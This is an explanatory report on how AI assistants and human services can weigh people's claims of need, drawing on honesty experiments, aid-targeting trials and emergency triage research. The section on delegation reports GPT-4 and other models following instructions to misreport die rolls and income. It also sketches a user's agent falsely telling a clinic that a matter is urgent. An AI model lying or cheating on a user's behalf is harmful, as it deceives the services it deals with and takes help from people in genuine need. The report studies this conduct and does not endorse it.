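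Some of those honest people will have chosen the machine out of embarrassment. Roddel (2025) describes research led by Jianna Jin, a marketing professor at the University of Notre Dame, in which shoppers buying products such as diarrhoea medicine or acne cream preferred a chatbot. PsyPost's *Why would shoppers prefer chatbots to humans* reports that in one of the experiments, 595 people discussed skincare concerns with a real chatbot and were more willing to give their email address to it than to a human agent. An email address is a much smaller disclosure than a symptom, but if people are also more reluctant to tell a human their symptoms, audits aimed at those who choose the machine would burden the people who find their problems hardest to talk about.

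The machines in the Zurich experiments date from 2013 and 2014 and couldn't hold a conversation. A modern assistant can, which might restore some of the feeling of talking to someone. The evidence on this is mixed. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite a later experiment in which people reporting a private random draw were again more honest with a human than with a chatbot. But they were as honest on a standard online form as in a chat with a person, so people may not always be less honest on forms.

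Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used a more capable model and a different game. They had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Chatting before play raised cooperation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 49% to 84%, no lower than cooperation with a human partner. That counts against the idea that people always treat machines worse. But a player who betrays a partner in a repeated game can expect retaliation in later rounds, whereas a student who invents a winning flip can expect none because nobody will know.

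### When the machine can check

Students in Zurich ran no risk of a penalty. Protte and Mir Djawadi added that risk in an experiment with 170 students in Paderborn, Germany. Each student drew a numbered card from an urn and reported the number to a computer. One winner per session received €15 times the reported number, unless an auditor caught them exaggerating. The researchers had secretly put a 2 on 95 of the 100 cards, so they could identify lies much more precisely than in a coin-tossing task.

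The auditor was more likely to check a high number, and more likely to penalise a big exaggeration than a small one. A winner whose true number was 2 had a 10% chance of a penalty after reporting 3 and a 40% chance after reporting 6. A penalised winner still got €15. Reporting 6 therefore paid an average of 0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60, twice the €30 for telling the truth. The penalty was too light to deter anyone who cared only about the average prize, yet about half the students were honest.

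A person carried out the audit for some students, and an algorithm did for others. The researchers explained the audit rules to half the groups. They told the others only that the person or the algorithm would decide whether to check and whether to reduce the prize.

| Auditor | Rules | Honest | Exaggerated, but below 6 | Claimed a 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | known | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
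| Algorithm | known | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Person | hidden | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Algorithm | hidden | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

When students knew the rules, it made no difference whether a person or an algorithm applied them. When the rules were hidden, students who lied to the algorithm told bigger lies than those who lied to a person, and nearly half of all students in the algorithm group claimed the maximum. Counting honest students, the average exaggeration was 2.2 points when an algorithm applied hidden rules and 1.1 or 1.2 in the other three groups.

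An assistant usually resembles the secretive algorithm, because users don't know how it weighs what they say. If the result holds elsewhere, publishing the audit rules would roughly halve the average exaggeration. Students who knew the rules did exaggerate moderately more often, which fits the worry that people will calculate how much they can get away with, but hiding the rules didn't make the algorithm's group more honest overall.

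The comparison between the two hidden-rule groups is quite uncertain. It rests on 39 liars, and the proportion of students who lied did not differ significantly among the four groups. An experimenter also checked the winner's card even when an algorithm was supposed to be the auditor. The difference between known and hidden rules for the algorithm was larger and is more trustworthy.

In the same experiment, 64.0% of men and 35.8% of women exaggerated. If that difference holds beyond this sample of German students, an allocator that marked down every claim by the same amount would harm women more than men.

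### Letting an agent do the lying

A user may soon have an AI agent of their own that books the appointment or asks for the refund. The person then needn't tell the lie at all. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how this affects honesty. In their first study, 597 people took part in a die-roll task that paid from 1 to 6 cents for each of ten rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others gave instructions to a machine in one of three ways:

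- Under explicit rules, they specified which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, which were honest, partly dishonest or always a 6.
- With a general goal, they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules, about 50% when they chose training data, and only about 15% when they set a goal. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the proportions were almost the same among those who did.

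People apparently find it easier to ask for profit than to write "if I roll a 2, report a 6", even when they expect much the same result. The economist Agne Kajackaite, who was not involved in the research, singled out this finding in Scientific American. Setting a dial between accuracy and profit is a vaguer kind of dishonesty than reporting a false number, so the 15% and the 95% don't measure exactly the same behavior. But the pattern remained when the researchers renamed the ends of the dial, and when they compared the numbers the machines would report.

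Delegating to an agent could remove much of the protection that an allocator gets from people's dislike of lying. Suppose Dana tells her agent to get the earliest appointment it can. The clinic's assistant asks the agent whether the matter is urgent, and the agent says yes. Dana didn't ask it to lie, and she may never learn what it said. If the 90 routine users produced false claims as often as Köbis and colleagues' participants chose dishonesty, the ten places would yield about 72 when users spoke for themselves and about 20 when they gave their agents a goal, almost the same as the 19 from a lottery.

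Köbis and colleagues tested whether an agent would refuse to lie by having 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. According to Neuroscience News' *When Machines Become Our Moral Loophole*, when the instructions asked for maximum cheating, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%, even though the humans could earn a bonus by complying.

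In a second game, participants earned money and declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross, so underreporting took money from the charity. GPT-4 still complied with 61% of requests to declare nothing, and humans with 26%. Claims of urgency resemble this game more than the die roll, because a false claim takes a place from someone else. Both rates were lower than in the die roll, which suggests that people and models hold back more when they can see who loses, although a user's agent will rarely know who else is waiting.

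These models and the three others in the study, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current agents. The researchers reduced compliance most by adding a specific prohibition to the end of the user's instructions, such as one against misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. A general reminder about honesty in the system's own instructions worked less well. A clinic doesn't control either set of instructions in someone else's agent.

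A booking system controls its own questions, so it could ask the patient, rather than the agent, to confirm statements such as "I have had chest pain today". Exaggerating would then require an explicit lie, as it did in the rule-writing condition, and people seem to dislike telling one. The confirmation would also reveal when an agent had exaggerated without its user wanting it to. These experiments did not test this step, and an agent that can fill in forms may also be able to tick the confirmation box.

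### Saying too little to a machine

People may lie more freely to a machine and also give it less information that is useful. Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues found this in an experiment published in *Nature Health* and described in the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026). They asked 500 people to write a report of either an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read it.

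The reports meant for the chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency. They were also about a tenth shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6. The 27-character difference could be just politeness, but it is also long enough to include a symptom such as "and my neck has gone stiff", which can mean that a headache needs emergency care.

This experiment measures how much people leave out when they have nothing to gain by sounding ill. The researchers found the same effect among participants who had the symptoms at the time. This matters because most participants were only imagining having them, and someone alarmed by a real headache might write more.

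The researchers offer several possible reasons. People may think an AI will match them to a standard pattern and ignore what is unusual about their case. They may also doubt that it can diagnose anything, or worry about privacy. None of these is a reason to distrust what they did write.

In a larger study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with 1,298 people in the UK and concluded that people would do better with an online search or their own judgment. One of the researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that these participants, too, gave the chatbots incomplete information.

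An assistant that has learned to expect exaggeration could easily make this worse. It might take a short, vague message as a sign that the sender invented the symptom, when the sender left out details because they didn't think a machine would use them.

Reis and colleagues recommend that chatbots ask for missing details and show users examples of good descriptions. Asking questions seems safer when help is scarce, because an example of a convincing emergency also helps people who want to fake one. Users who only want advice have little reason to fake anything, so showing them examples can do little harm.

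Headaches and flu are not embarrassing, so the experiment doesn't show how people report embarrassing problems. Jin's results with shoppers suggest that people might be more willing to tell a chatbot than a receptionist about incontinence or an eating disorder, while the Würzburg results suggest that they would describe the problem to the chatbot less fully. Both could be true of the same person, who might mention the problem only to the chatbot but give it too little information to help.

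## Field experiments on self-reported need in aid programmes

People in laboratory experiments usually stand to gain a few dollars by lying, whereas someone who describes their poverty or illness in an aid application may stand to receive an income for years. Researchers have worked with governments and charities to vary how people apply, then compared who got help with who needed it.

### A short trip and a later check

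Indonesia's Program Keluarga Harapan pays poor families with children or a pregnant mother an average of $130 a year for six years. It is meant for about the poorest 5% of households. Officials can't observe what a family spends, so they predict it from about 30 facts that are easier to check, such as the type of roof, the size of the house and whether there is a motorbike. The prediction is rough, so even the poorest households rarely have more than a 40% chance of passing this asset test, and some households that spend twice the eligibility limit still have a 5% to 10% chance.

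Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, randomly divided 400 villages between two ways of enrolling people. In half the villages, officials listed households that seemed likely to qualify, visited them at home and enrolled those that passed a test. In the other half, households had to travel to a registration desk, queue and answer the same questions. Officials then repeated the test at the homes of most of those who passed. The trip and the wait cost the average household about $1.70 in fares and lost earnings.

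The researchers measured families' spending before anyone in the villages heard about the programme, so they knew who was poor. Where people had to apply, 16% of the poorest households got the money, compared with 7% where officials chose whom to visit. Among the better-off half of the population, the share was 1% where people had to apply and 2.5% where officials chose. Recipients in the application villages had spent 21% less than recipients in the other villages. With one adjustment for location, this gap was only 11% and could be due to chance, but in a larger sample of recipients it was 18% to 19%.

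More of the poorest got the money when they had to apply for it, even though the extra burden might have been expected to exclude more of them. This was probably because the officials' lists had missed many of them, and applying let them put themselves forward. Among households with the same predicted spending, those that actually spent less were more likely to apply, so the decision to apply gave officials information that the asset test couldn't.

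Most of the poorest still got nothing under either method. About 40% of them never applied, and the asset test rejected many of those who did.

### Why a longer trip didn't help

Among the application villages, the researchers also varied the distance to the desk, which averaged 0.27 km in some and 1.83 km in others.

| Registration desk | Poor households that applied | Other households that applied |
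| --- | --- | --- |
| Near | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Far | 53.2% | 34.1% |

The longer trip deterred about one in ten of the poor households that would otherwise have applied, and about one in eight of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

Other burdens were hard to enforce. In an earlier version of the paper, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) describe a rule requiring husband and wife to apply together unless they brought a letter from a neighbourhood leader explaining why one of them couldn't come. About 29% of applicants brought a letter, and the rule had no detectable effect on who applied. When queues grew long in a pilot, villagers gave each other numbers and waited at home.

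Better-off households seem to have stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test. At village meetings, facilitators had explained that the money was for the very poor and that officials would check the answers. A household with typical spending had a 3.6% chance of getting the money if it applied, which made an application worth about $4.70 a year on average, compared with $52 a year for a household with a 40% chance.

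Alatas and colleagues fitted a model of these decisions to their data and used it to simulate what would have happened if every household had expected the same chance of success. About 46% of both poor and other households applied in the simulation, so the sorting almost disappeared. No village required a trip without also testing applicants, so the evidence on the effect of a burden alone comes from this model, which also overstates how many poor households would apply. But the experiment does show directly that adding to the burden achieved little once there was a test.

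The example of the hundred users shows how a small burden and a check work together. When help is worth 10 to each urgent user and 8 to each routine one, a form heavy enough to deter Dana left a total of 20, and a lottery yielded 82. If the assistant instead checks every claim before helping, and the check accepts all true claims and catches 95% of false ones, a false claim is worth at most 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 to Dana. A form with a burden of 0.4 is then enough to deter her. The ten urgent users get all the places and lose 4 between them on the form, for a total of 96, not counting the burden of ten checks on the assistant. Without the form, all 90 routine users would have no reason not to claim urgency, and the assistant would have to check 100 claims.

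Aid programmes have to verify what applicants report, because some will misreport despite the check. In the Indonesian trial, about a third of the households that officials visited after a successful interview failed the second test at home. Alatas and colleagues attribute this to substantial under-reporting of assets during the interview.

It also helped that people knew roughly who would pass but didn't know the exact formula. About half the households in the model judged their chances by their general standard of living rather than by the assets in the formula. If all of them had understood the formula, well-off families with few of the listed assets would have applied, and the aid would have gone to people who were about 5% better off on average. In the Paderborn experiment, people told bigger lies to an algorithm when its rules were hidden, but those rules described the chance of a check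 and the size of the penalty rather than which answers would qualify. An assistant could announce how often it checks claims and what happens when one proves false, without publishing a list of the answers that earn priority.

For the same government budget, the application system reduced the poverty gap, a measure of how far people fall below the poverty line, by 29% to 41% more than the usual system. These figures account for applicants' time and fares. In the paper's 2013 version, households that got nothing bore an estimated 87% of those costs, so the system helped the poor as a group partly at the expense of people it turned away.

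### Vouchers in Kenya and closed offices in the United States

In *Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism*, Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) tried an even lighter ordeal in western Kenya, with chlorine for treating drinking water. Many families there accept free chlorine and then waste it by not using it. The researchers recruited 1,118 parents of babies at four clinics, according to *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials. They offered some parents chlorine at half price, delivered it free to others, and gave the rest twelve monthly vouchers, each exchangeable for a free bottle at a shop or the clinic. Three to five months later they tested the water in the parents' homes. The results for chlorine use come from IFPRI's *Free vouchers provide an efficient means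 to target disease prevention technology*, an account by one of the researchers.

| How parents got chlorine | Obtained any | Had chlorine in their water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half price | 52% | 12.4% |
| Monthly vouchers | 85% | 32.9% |
| Free delivery | nearly all | 33.9% |

Parents redeemed only 40% of the vouchers for free chlorine, yet almost as many homes had treated water as when chlorine was delivered free. The vouchers screened out 88% of the households that would have accepted free chlorine without using it, and very few of those that would have used it. Poorer households were more likely to redeem vouchers, while richer ones were more likely to buy chlorine at half price. J-PAL's *Scaling up coupons for safe water treatment in Kenya* reports that related work in Kenya and Malawi also kept most of the benefits of free distribution with less waste.

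The families who dropped out didn't care much about chlorine, and nobody had to make a claim to get it. A voucher, like a short form, would do little to stop people from claiming a $50 refund. Vouchers suit help that people accept because it is free and then don't use. For example, a clinic's assistant could ask patients to confirm a nurse's call on the morning it is due, and give the unconfirmed times to others. Someone too ill to look at their phone would also lose the call, so the clinic would still need to contact patients whose last messages were worrying.

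In the United States, a burden that looked similarly small did serious harm. The Social Security Administration's local offices help people apply for disability benefits, although other officials make the medical decisions. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied 118 office closures by comparing areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. Closures reduced applications by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits by 16%.

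After the closures, a typical postcode area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per quarter. Awards fell by a larger proportion than applications, whereas they would have fallen by a smaller one if the burdens had deterred mainly weak claims. If all the missing awards belonged to people who no longer applied, about 79% of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with roughly half of all applications before the closures. Some people may instead have still applied but lost awards because they made a worse case without help, which is no better as a way of choosing recipients.

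The closures had the largest effects on people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Waits at neighbouring offices rose by only about five minutes, and the drive to the nearest office by about ten. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices, 4% to the longer drive, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. Lost time alone would explain the decisions not to apply only if a deterred applicant's time were valued at about $100 an hour.

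American disability claims also go through a strict check, so a small burden followed by a check does not always screen applicants well. One probable reason for the difference is that American applicants had to produce the evidence themselves, by completing long forms and supplying medical records. Indonesian applicants answered an official's questions, and another official could visit their homes to check. A check deters the right people only if those in real need expect to pass it, and a person with little schooling who loses help with the paperwork may expect to fail however ill they are.

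An assistant that wants the Indonesian result should therefore look up what it can, such as a delivery record or a previous appointment, before asking a user for proof. If it does need documents, the people who most need help sending them may have the best claims.

Other American evidence is less discouraging. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment by Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo in which helping people apply for food stamps led to recipients who were healthier on average and got smaller benefits, so the usual hassle had kept out less needy people. Alatas and colleagues mention a study of disability insurance in which, when delays were longer, the remaining applicants had higher later mortality. Whether the closures did more harm than good also depends on whom the benefits are for. Using the government's own standard of severity, Deshpande and Li estimate that the harm was 5.4 times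 the savings and other benefits, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only people with the most severe conditions deserve support, the closures did more good than harm.

### When answers decide who gets aid

An agency can avoid burdening people with applications by sending everyone a questionnaire, but people may then learn which answers bring money. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Benjamin Olken and Sudarno Sumarto tested this in Indonesia, where the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to its census of household assets in randomly chosen provinces. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight note in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) that the question led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey. Television sales didn't fall, so people apparently kept buying televisions but didn't report them. The gap in reporting had faded by a later survey.

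If the 16% is right, about five in six households that would otherwise have admitted to owning a television still did so, although many had a reason to look poorer. That fits the laboratory finding that most people give up much of what they could gain by lying. It also means that a service can get some useful information from an answer people have a reason to falsify, as long as it doesn't rely on that answer alone.

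Officials can also falsify answers. Björkegren and colleagues cite research from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for deciding who was poor. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget, and there were stories of families hiding their possessions and even borrowing children. More questions don't necessarily help, because each one can make eligibility harder to verify when the people running the programme are corrupt.

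Björkegren and colleagues developed a scoring rule on the assumption that people would manipulate it. They tested it with 1,557 people in Kenya, using a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. Some digital lenders collect similar data to decide who gets credit.

First, the researchers randomly offered people money to change particular phone habits, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts, to measure how hard each habit was to change. People found it easier to change what they sent than what they received, and easier to change texts than calls. They also found it easier to change the average length of their calls than how much the length varied. The researchers then built a rule that allowed for these differences. Finally, they offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners.

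An ordinary scoring rule gives the most weight to whatever best predicts income among people who aren't trying to influence it. The new rule gives less weight to signals that are easy to fake. Suppose a rule adds w points for each extra text, and sending m extra texts takes effort worth cm²/2 points to the sender. People will then send w/c extra texts, which raises their scores by w²/c. If c were the same for everyone, all scores would rise equally and the ranking would stay the same. But suppose c is 1 for someone with plenty of free time and 4 for someone with none. With w = 2, their scores rise by 4 and 1, so the first person gains an unearned lead of 3 points. With w = 1, the lead falls to 0.75. Halving the weight halves the information texts add to the score, but reduces the distortion by three-quarters.

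When participants learned how the rules worked, the ordinary rule became 23% less accurate on average and the new one about 8% less accurate. Disclosing the new rule did much less damage, though people could still manipulate it to some extent.

A developer could use the same method before letting an assistant ration help. It could pay testers to pass as urgent users, see which features of their conversations they changed most easily, and give those features less weight. Wording would probably lose most of its weight. Features such as a long history of appointments are harder to fake, but a newcomer with a real emergency doesn't have them either. The Kenyan test concerned income, intelligence and general activity, which the researchers could measure independently. To learn which signs of despair are reliable, a developer would first need people whose despair it had established in some other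 way.

### Asking the neighbours

Neighbours know things that a form leaves out, such as who has lost a job or has a relative sending money. But in a larger Indonesian trial covering 600 villages, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues found that when communities chose the recipients, they identified the poor less accurately than the asset test did (*Targeting the poor*).

Reshma Hussam, Natalia Rigol and Benjamin Roth asked small business owners in India to rank one another to find out who would make the best use of a cash grant. The rankings were informative, but people distorted their answers when those answers could influence who got a grant. Small payments for accurate answers helped restore honesty. The researchers judged accuracy using a method related to the Bayesian truth serum. As Björkegren and colleagues point out, such a method requires gathering reports from the community each time,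 whereas a scoring rule can work with data that a service already has.

The method suits shopkeepers better than Dana's panic, because several neighbours know the same shop and each reports on someone else. An assistant usually hears only from the user, about the user. It could ask the user to name a friend or relative who can confirm their account, but a user with an abusive partner may have good reason to tell only the assistant. A friend who agrees to help also has the same motive to exaggerate as the user, and a small payment is unlikely to outweigh a friendship.

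### Need that nobody else can see

The check on applicants' claims is the hardest part of the Indonesian system to copy for feelings. If an applicant leaves a motorbike off a questionnaire, neighbours have still seen it and an official may find it, but distress may leave no evidence. Without the check, the small burden of applying loses most of its power to deter people who don't need the help.

In the example of the hundred users, help is worth 10 to urgent users and 8 to routine ones, so a check that catches only half of false claims leaves a lie worth up to 4 to Dana. The form must then impose a burden of 4, which reduces the total to 60, well below the lottery's 82. Even if checking takes no resources, the check must catch more than about 77% of false claims, without rejecting any true ones, for this combination to beat the lottery. That may be realistic for a missing parcel, but it seems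 very unlikely for despair described in a text chat, where any mistakes would fall on people who really are desperate. A weaker check is enough if routine users want the help much less than urgent ones do.

Shame may also do more to stop people from reporting distress than it did to stop these villagers from reporting poverty. When the Indonesian researchers asked 237 people why they hadn't applied, only one chose an answer about being seen as poor. People who hide a mental illness or an addiction may well answer differently, and a service that helps only those who ask will miss them. Officials overlooked some poor families who later came forward, and the registration desks didn't reach families who stayed at home. Brazil's Bolsa Família, a large cash programme for poor families, both takes applications and has officials select families. An assistant can likewise let users ask for urgent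 help and also offer it to those who describe something alarming without asking.

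## How triage in human services handles claims of need

*Triage* means sorting people by urgency when a service can't help them all at once. Hospitals, doctors' surgeries and housing agencies do it daily. Like an AI assistant, a triage nurse can't feel a patient's pain, but the nurse can watch the patient breathe and take a pulse. These services have tried several ways of combining what people say with what staff can observe or look up.

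### Four questions in the emergency department

About 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, which sorts patients into five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) lists four questions for the nurse to answer in order.

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now? Patients who are unresponsive or can't breathe adequately go to level 1, usually without having to say anything.
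2. Is the situation high-risk? Signs of a stroke, chest pain that suggests a heart attack, new confusion, and severe pain or distress can all put a patient at level 2.
3. How many kinds of resources will the patient need? The nurse predicts this from experience, counting such things as laboratory tests, scans and intravenous fluids. Two or more kinds mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
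4. Are the vital signs dangerous? If an adult's pulse is above 100, breathing rate above 20 a minute or oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse reconsiders and may raise the level.

Claims of pain matter most at the second question. The nurse judges severe pain by the patient's report, "corroborated with clinical observation", and considers level 2 for any rating of 7 out of 10 or more, but a high rating doesn't guarantee level 2. If someone with an injured ankle rates the pain at 10, the nurse should accept the rating and treat the pain with ice, elevation and perhaps painkillers. The patient can still wait as long as the foot's nerves and blood supply are sound. A patient who gives the same rating during a sickle cell crisis should go to level 2, because the pain comes from a disorder affecting the whole body.

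The nurse uses a patient's pain rating to decide on pain relief, and the likely cause of the pain to decide their place in the queue. The nurse therefore doesn't have to work out whether a 10 is really a 7. Patients gain little by exaggerating the number, though they could still lie about the kind of pain.

The fourth question mainly helps people who look or sound better than they are. In one of the handbook's examples, an alert elderly patient complains only of dizziness but has a pulse of 32 and belongs at level 1. In an Iranian study the handbook cites, nurses moved 551 patients up from level 3 to level 2, and nearly 98% of them had a fast pulse or fast breathing. Vital signs can raise a patient's priority at this step but not lower it, so a normal pulse doesn't discredit a report of chest pain. This is sensible because some heart drugs keep the pulse normal in people who are very ill.

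Some claims need no support from vital signs. Patients who report a recent sexual assault or say they are suicidal should go to level 2. Outbursts and combativeness at the desk also count as signs of severe distress, so a patient who suffers quietly may end up behind one who shouts. The nurse cannot use the index to tell whether the shouting is genuine.

The association also warns that colleagues sometimes press triage nurses to lower a patient's level because the department is full. The latest version of the index dropped wording that encouraged nurses to consider free beds. The level is supposed to record how much danger the patient is in, and someone else can then decide how to handle the shortage. If nurses lowered levels on busy days, a level 3 would mean something different on those days than on quiet ones.

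### How often triage goes wrong

*Over-triage* gives a case higher priority than its true urgency warrants, and *under-triage* gives it lower priority. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) measured both in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California by comparing the triage level the nurse assigned with the care the patient later received. It classed 28.9% of visits as over-triaged and 3.3% as under-triaged.

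Although nurses usually erred on the side of caution, rating almost nine patients too urgent for each one they rated not urgent enough, they put only 65.9% of those who turned out to need life-stabilising treatment at level 1 or 2. So few patients are this ill that missing a third of them barely affects the overall rate. Triage was less accurate for children. MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?* reports that in more than a million visits, nurses over-triaged 58.5% of children and under-triaged 7.4%.

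The average delay from these errors was small. *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same adult visits, found that under-triaged patients with serious illness waited 8 minutes longer for care than similar patients whom nurses had triaged correctly. Over-triaged patients with minor problems spent 42 minutes longer in the department than similar patients. The 8-minute average can include a few much longer delays. The delays were probably short partly because hospital staff can reassess people in the waiting room. An assistant that answers once and closes the conversation can't do this, so the same error could do more harm.

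Nobody knows how many of the over-triaged patients had exaggerated, and the nurses may just have been cautious. The figures may also miss some of the harm from disbelief, because the researchers measured patients' need by the care they received. If staff doubted someone from arrival to discharge and ordered few tests, the records would make the low priority look correct. The researchers also had to exclude people who left before anyone saw them.

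For mental distress, the index hardly sorts patients. Lurie Children's *ER Triage for Children's Behavioral Health Too Often Wrong, Shows Bias* describes a study of 74,564 visits by children to 15 American emergency departments. According to ALiEM's *Mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, nurses put 83.5% of these children at level 2 and over-triaged 57% of visits. This is close to pooling, since a level shared by five in six patients gives staff little help in choosing whom to see first, though responding quickly to every child in distress may well be right.

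### Whose word counts for less

In *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023) tested whether racial gaps in triage depend on how much staff must rely on the patient's word. They studied 297,355 adult visits to one American hospital, which then used its own triage rules. The table gives the odds that staff sent a patient straight to the area for the most serious cases, relative to White patients and adjusted for age, gender, arrival by ambulance and how the visit ended. A figure below 1 means lower odds than for White patients.

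| Complaint | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest pain | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Any pain | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Fever | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Altered mental state, reported by someone else | 1.06 | 1.07 |

The gaps appeared for symptoms that only the patient could report. The researchers detected none for complaints that somebody had measured or observed, though the last row covers only 638 visits, so a large gap could have been missed. For suspected strokes and one type of heart attack, a protocol sent every patient to the high-priority area, so no gap could arise.

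Milder chest pain on average among Black and Hispanic patients is an unlikely explanation, because among patients who ended up in the high-priority area, Black patients had 47% higher odds of having started somewhere less urgent, and 68% higher odds if they came with chest pain. Staff had underestimated how urgent these patients' cases were and had to move them later. Prejudice is one possible reason. Peitzman and colleagues also mention stoicism, poor access to interpreters, and differences in how people describe symptoms.

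Written records contain similar doubts. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, used software to search 13 million clinical notes for wording that cast doubt on the patient, such as "claims", "insists" or "poor historian". Such wording appeared in 0.82% of notes. Compared with notes about White patients, its odds were 29% higher in notes about Black patients, 15% lower for Asian patients and about the same for Hispanic patients. Most of the gap between Black and White patients came from doubts about whether patients could give a reliable account, and less from doubts about their sincerity. Later clinicians read these notes, so they can encounter a doubt that was recorded years earlier.

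Women also seem to get less treatment than men when they report pain. *Sex bias in pain management decisions*, whose data include 21,851 emergency patients with pain, found that women were less likely to get pain relief than men who reported the same pain score. King's College London's *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men* adds that the gap appeared at every pain score and age, whether the doctor was male or female, and that nurses were less likely to record women's scores. *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* found that women with abdominal pain waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for a first painkiller.

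Clinicians may undertreat pain even when they believe the patient. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia*, an analysis of 106,888 air-ambulance missions, suggests that clinicians may also worry more about the side effects of strong painkillers in women. But *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, a review, reports that clinicians tend to see women's pain as exaggerated and less credible, though one study found the opposite.

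An allocator that discounts all claims equally hurts people who speak plainly, as Kartik's model showed. In practice, the discount also depends on who is speaking, and an assistant trained on past triage decisions or clinical notes could learn to do the same. Fixed protocols can prevent this unequal discounting where staff have something to measure, but they don't help with pain or despair, where staff depend on the patient's word.

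### When an online form replaced the phone queue

Until recently, patients in England who wanted to see a general practitioner (GP) usually had to ring the surgery at 8am and hope to get through. In the 2021 opinion column *Digital access has opened the floodgates to patient demand*, Mathew, a London GP, argued that free healthcare had never really been free. Patients had paid "in time and inconvenience", which put them off unless they really needed a doctor, and this filtering effect is the argument for ordeals.

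In the column *E-consultations are increasing the GP workload*, Salisbury, an Oxford GP, agreed that online forms had brought in a large number of minor requests, but objected to using barriers to reduce them. Salisbury argued that most people can't tell whether a symptom is serious, and expected barriers to keep away "precisely the wrong patients".

The country has since removed much of the barrier. *AI Triage in Primary Care* reports that English GPs received about 2.7 million online requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. The largest analysis of the effects is *Digital Triage in General Practice*, in which the blogger amcunningham72 used public data on about 6,000 practices, divided into thirds by how many online requests they received.

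| Measure | Fewest online requests | Most online requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered calls and online requests per 1,000 patients per working day | 20.7 | 25.5 |
| The same, between 8am and 10am | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Patients reporting a good overall experience | 80% | 74% |
| Cancers found by urgent referral, poorest fifth of areas | 48.5% | 50.4% |
| Diabetes patients meeting all three treatment targets | 46.2% | 45.1% |

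The first two rows come from a smaller set of about 4,300 practices with data on phone calls. They support Mathew's view that the inconvenience of the old system had held demand down. The cancer figures give some support to Salisbury. In the poorest areas, practices that relied heavily on forms found a larger share of their cancers through urgent referral, which suggests that the phone queue had been keeping some seriously ill people out. There was no such difference in richer areas.

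Most measures cover a single month, and practices were not randomly assigned to use forms, so better-run practices in poor areas may have adopted them sooner. Patient satisfaction was lower in practices with more online requests, even after allowing for size and deprivation. A randomised trial of telephone triage, which the blogger also cites, found that triage increased total contacts by 33% without reducing clinicians' overall workload.

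### Invented symptoms and understated ones

A form makes it easy to exaggerate. Rog, a GP in Runcorn, writes in the column *Total triage as an antidote to selfish patients* that some patients answered follow-up questions by claiming red-flag symptoms (warning signs of serious illness) that they didn't have. They wanted an urgent GP appointment, but the practice sent them to A&E, the hospital emergency department. This is one doctor's anecdote, and Rog doesn't say how many patients did this or how the practice knew the symptoms were false.

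The outcome resembles Crawford and Sobel's model, because these patients wanted more help than the practice would offer but didn't want a night in A&E. Sending them to A&E is the right response to the symptoms they reported, and it gives them no reason to lie. The practice doesn't have to decide who is lying, and patients who really have the symptoms get the right care.

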